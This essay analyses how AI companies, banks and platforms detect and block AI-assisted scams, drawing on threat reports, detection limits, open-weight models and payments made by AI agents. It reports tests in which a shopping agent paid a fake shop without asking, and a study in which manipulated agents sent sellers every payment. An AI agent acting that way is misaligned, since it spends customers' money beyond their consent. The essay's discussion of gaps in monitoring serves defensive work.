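OpenAI therefore had a list of victims with a forecast of their next payment, which no bank had. It banned the accounts, but its report on the case doesn't mention warning the victims or their banks.

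Other cases involve false identities. Anthropic (2025) found customers running a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen card details and services that invent identities. In a scheme OpenAI calls "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers who could recover fraud victims' money, and one of their websites imitated the FBI's complaint centre. Google disabled a Gemini account belonging to North Korean cryptocurrency thieves in 2025. The group also used deepfakes of people in the cryptocurrency industry to trick targets into installing malware, but Google doesn't say that Gemini made them, so closing the account may not have affected that part of the scheme.

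### How the accounts came to light

When OpenAI names the source of a lead on a scam, the source is usually Meta or its messaging service, WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network near the Cambodian town of Poipet that ran investment, romance, gambling and fake police scams. WhatsApp noticed the network first. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) credits Meta with a lead on another suspected Cambodian scam. In a third case, OpenAI reported accounts to Meta, which traced them to a new scam compound.

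It is harder to tell how often the companies' own classifiers, programs that scan conversations for misuse, find scammers without help. The clearest case of a classifier starting an investigation did not involve fraud. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research, and investigators then uncovered the platform that had sent it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

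A classifier for scams has the same base-rate problem as a bank's monitoring, so someone has to investigate before banning anyone. Scams are also hard to detect from requests alone, because a scammer's request often matches an honest one. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps, which told users that everyone was human. In two weeks the personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio also paid real people to make video calls, so a user who asked for proof could see a human on screen. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any single conversation.

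Google had the same difficulty with the "Outsider Enterprise", a network it sued in June 2026. Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026) reports that Google blames the group for more than a million scam websites. Members allegedly asked Gemini and other models for ordinary-looking code, such as a page for redeeming gifts, and fed it into software that produced live scam sites. PYMNTS's *AI Scam Surge Prompts Google to File Lawsuit* reports that the software cost as little as $88 a week.

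| Case | Who supplied the first lead | Response | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Date Bait" | Not public | Bans | Unknown |
| Poipet network | WhatsApp | Bans; signals shared with other companies and authorities | Unknown |
| Dating apps | Not public | Bans; details sent to Apple, Google and other AI companies | Unknown |
| North Korean cryptocurrency thieves | Not public | Account disabled | Unknown |
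| Outsider Enterprise | Not public | Lawsuit; phone companies blocked texts | Probably some |

### Whether anyone kept their money

The last column is mostly blank because an AI company rarely learns whether a victim paid. OpenAI's evidence on losses comes largely from what scammers typed, and they may exaggerate to impress a supervisor. The Poipet network's messages suggest hundreds of targets and individual losses of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify either.

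A ban can interrupt a conversation before the victim pays, but the scammer can open another account or use another translator. Many of the romance scammers' conversations in OpenAI's 2025 report had failed anyway, some because the target recognised the scam. Nobody can say how much money the bans saved without knowing what the victims would have done if the scammers had not been banned.

The Outsider Enterprise is the most likely exception. Google worked with AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile to block many of the group's texts, according to an article that Schneier quotes in *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini* (2026). A person who never receives the text can't enter card details on the page it links to. But it was the phone companies, not the monitoring of Gemini, that stopped those messages.

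AI companies may prevent more losses by answering potential victims than by banning scammers. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to check for scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it. These checks give the target a second opinion from outside the conversation with the scammer, which deceived customers usually lack. But the comparison includes only the scam use that OpenAI recognises. People who ask whether a message is a scam are also already suspicious, while the bookkeeper in the invoice scam had just heard a familiar voice and would have had no reason to ask.

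### Models that nobody monitors

AI companies' monitoring does not cover open-weight models run privately. Anyone can download such a model and use it on their own computer, where its developer cannot see conversations and has no account to close.

The reports contain a few glimpses of this use. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the ban didn't affect the finished system because it ran on local models. OpenAI's 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

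Better monitoring by AI companies can therefore look more effective than it is. Suppose 60 of every 100 scammers who use AI rely on a monitored service, and the companies catch half of them. If stricter checks push 30 of the 60 to private models and the companies still catch half of those who remain, their detection rate is unchanged, but they catch only 15 of every 100 scammers instead of 30.

### What an AI company and a bank could tell each other

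The two kinds of company see nearly opposite halves of a scam. If the fraudster in the invoice scam had used a chatbot to write to the building firm, the evidence would have been divided like this:

| | AI company | Sending bank | Receiving bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false message | Yes, if its model wrote or translated it | No | No |
| Who the target is | Sometimes | Yes | Only the name on the payment |
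| The mule's account number | If the fraudster typed it | Yes | Yes |
| Whether money moved | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the story is true | Not from one message | No | No |

A letter announcing new bank details is harmless when a real merchant writes it, and a £23,000 payment to a new account may be harmless too, but the two together are much more suspicious. The account number is probably the most useful thing for the AI company to share, because the company could send it without the rest of the conversation, perhaps before any money moved. The receiving bank could then watch the account.

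Existing channels mostly connect technology companies to each other. OpenAI exchanges leads with Meta, and Anthropic told Apple and Google about the dating apps. The closest thing to a common channel is the Global Signal Exchange, a clearing house for scam signals that Google launched in 2024 with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation. Banks can also get information indirectly, through police or a platform that has already received it.

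The law makes it harder for AI companies and banks to exchange information directly. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American financial institutions that share suspicions about money laundering with each other, but an AI company isn't a financial institution. A bank also can't tell an AI company that it has filed a suspicious activity report. European data protection law recognises fraud prevention as a possible reason to process personal data, but a company must still show that sharing the data is necessary and proportionate, which is easier for one account number than for months of private conversation.

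Privacy is a serious objection to sharing information, even where sharing is legal. People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and relationships, and an innocent person could lose a bank account because of a mistaken flag. A novelist or a company that trains staff to spot scams may ask for a convincing scam letter. Banks should therefore treat a signal from an AI company as a reason to review an account, not to close it.

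Competition also discourages AI companies from sharing signals and reporting misuse. A company that shares signals reveals something about its customers and detection methods to possible rivals, and one that reports more misuse than its competitors may seem to have more of it. AI companies also bear almost none of a scam's cost. Under the threshold rule, a company with no share of the loss has no direct financial reason to act on any flag, and the dating-app studio was a heavy user. Concern for reputation and fear of regulation give companies some reason to act, but they work best for cases that become public.

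### When software makes the payment

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, are starting to shop and pay on behalf of customers. A single agent may read the seller's website, choose the product and pay, which blurs the division between those who see the message and those who see the payment.

AI shopping agents also change what normal purchases look like. An agent may compare dozens of shops in seconds, then buy from one the customer has never used, at three in the morning, from a computer in a data centre. This can look to a bank like a thief using a stolen card. Suppose a bank flags 200 such payments a week and 40 are fraudulent, a precision of 20 per cent. If it also flags 1,800 honest purchases by agents because they look similar, precision drops to 2 per cent. The bank could stop flagging payments of this kind, but then it would miss the 40 frauds.

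Card networks and technology companies have responded with schemes that identify the agent and record what the customer allowed.

| Scheme (2025) | What it records or checks |
|---|---|
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Signed "mandates" stating what the customer asked for, the final basket and whether the customer was present |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A signature that lets a shop recognise an approved agent |
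| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A payment token tied to a registered agent and the customer's permission |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | A payment token limited to a particular seller and amount |

These records should help prevent unauthorised fraud, since a thief would need the customer's signature or token as well as the card number. They help less when the customer or the agent believes a lie. An instruction to buy a watch for under £300 is still valid if the shop is fake. The limits on amount and seller would at least stop the shop from charging more or passing the token to someone else.

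Suppose the building firm lets an agent pay invoices from approved suppliers. The fraudster emails new bank details, and the agent accepts them. The firm approved the supplier but not the account, and nobody deceived the bookkeeper, so the payment doesn't fit very well as either authorised or unauthorised fraud. But it may be easier to stop, because if the bank calls the bookkeeper, it will reach someone who hasn't heard the cloned voice and has no reason to defend the payment. The bank loses that advantage if its questions go to the agent.

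The public evidence on fraud through agents comes mostly from tests. In 2025, the browser security company Guardio asked Perplexity's Comet browser to buy a watch from a fake Walmart site. In some runs, the browser entered the stored address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it stopped or handed control to the user. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market of buying and selling agents. Malicious sellers manipulated some models into sending them every payment, while other models resisted. Both tests used models that are now old, and neither shows how often real customers lose money. UK Finance's statistics don't show this either, because they don't separate payments made by agents from other payments.

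### Which harms have to pass a later check

A payment gives the bank a chance to act even if every earlier check has failed. Many other harms have no equivalent step.

| Harm | Must it pass a monitored third party? | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | Yes | "Date Bait", paid by bank transfer and wallet |
| Fake merchants | Yes, when someone charges the card | Outsider Enterprise's copies of shops and banks |
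| Hiring fraud | Partly | Fake job applicants who used ChatGPT |
| Political persuasion | Often not | Posts about American data centres |
| Private manipulation | Often not | Covert recruitment of people in Syria |
| Theft of information | Often not | Data thefts by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates |

Hiring fraud falls between the fraud banks can detect and the fraud they can't, because a fake employee's wages pass through a bank but look like any other wages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes further bans of accounts that supported fake applicants, like those North Korea has placed at foreign companies. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) also describes scammers who posed as hiring managers, mainly in Eastern Europe. A bank can see the payment if a fake employer asks for a fee, but no bank is involved if the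 employer wants only a copy of a passport.

Political persuasion may pass through a platform, but the platform has to judge whether an account is fake, which is harder than noticing that a bank account has been emptied. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, often alongside links to real news. Most of the posts OpenAI identified attracted little or no response. X had independently suspended a group of accounts from a related campaign, so a later check existed in that case. OpenAI has a stake in the subject because it depends on data centres, but its conclusion that the campaign had little effect doesn't obviously serve that interest.

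Newspapers can be a weaker check than platforms. An Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The editor was the human check, and once an article had appeared, there was no payment to freeze. Some influence campaigns do pay for adverts or sponsored articles, but a bank would see only an ordinary purchase. Few people would want banks to decide which political messages customers may buy.

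When the material is meant for the public, investigators can sometimes find such campaigns without seeing anyone's conversations with a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes pro-Russian videos with suspected clones of real journalists' voices, which the group found by tracking the open internet.

Private manipulation leaves no such trace. In the Syrian case, a China-based user who apparently didn't speak Arabic used Claude to write recruitment messages in the local dialect, translate the replies and test whether the deception was convincing. Claude declined several of the most serious requests but helped with much of the rest. Anthropic may have been the only outside company able to see the conversation's purpose. If the user had run an open-weight model, perhaps only the target could have noticed the deception.

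When information is stolen, a later check may come too late to matter. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for theft and extortion, used Claude in a series of thefts. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another case, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. A bank may flag the stolen cards when someone uses them, and an exchange may flag a ransom payment, but neither can make the data private again.

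### Relying on later checks when models are widely available

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the main defences against phishing belong downstream, where email services and browsers can check the sender and the link, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) adds that restricting access becomes harder as more developers learn to build a given capability. It recommends preparing society to avoid, withstand and repair the harm instead of relying only on keeping models from people who would misuse them.

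The reports support much of this for payment fraud. The requests for dating personas and gift pages did look ordinary, and WhatsApp found the Poipet network before OpenAI did. Later checks also work whether the scammer used ChatGPT, a private model or no AI.

The argument is much weaker for harms that go through no later check, such as the recruitment in Syria. It also assumes that the later company will act, but Meta's records show that it didn't remove likely fraudsters. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues point out that a developer can't recall a model once others have downloaded it, and that users can remove its safeguards. The developer therefore can't withdraw the model if a later check turns out to be weak.

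Release decisions should therefore depend on which harms a model could help cause. Strong bank controls are a reason to worry less about releasing a model that writes more convincing fake invoices, but not about releasing one that is unusually good at stealing data or manipulating people in private. Most models can do several of these things, so the harm with the weakest later check should count most in the decision.

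Several published proposals would strengthen these checks:

- **More sharing.** OpenAI wants AI companies to exchange findings with hosting companies, social platforms and researchers. Adding banks, and starting with account numbers and wallet addresses, would extend this to the companies that can stop the money.
- **Verified access.** Anthropic argues that advanced biological abilities need trusted-access programmes, checks on accounts and institutions, and enough stored data to identify misuse. A lighter version could apply to business customers that run thousands of human-like personas, although smaller firms would bear more of the cost and users would lose some privacy.
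- **Identifiable agents.** In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Identifiers would help a bank tell an honest agent from a thief, and logs would help to establish whether the customer or the agent believed the lie.

Chan and colleagues warn that such measures could concentrate power and expose private activity, and they acknowledge that people can run agents without a large provider. A bank or shop could extend the rule to those agents by refusing payments from any that are unidentified, but the owner of a website that is only meant to be read has little reason to identify visitors.
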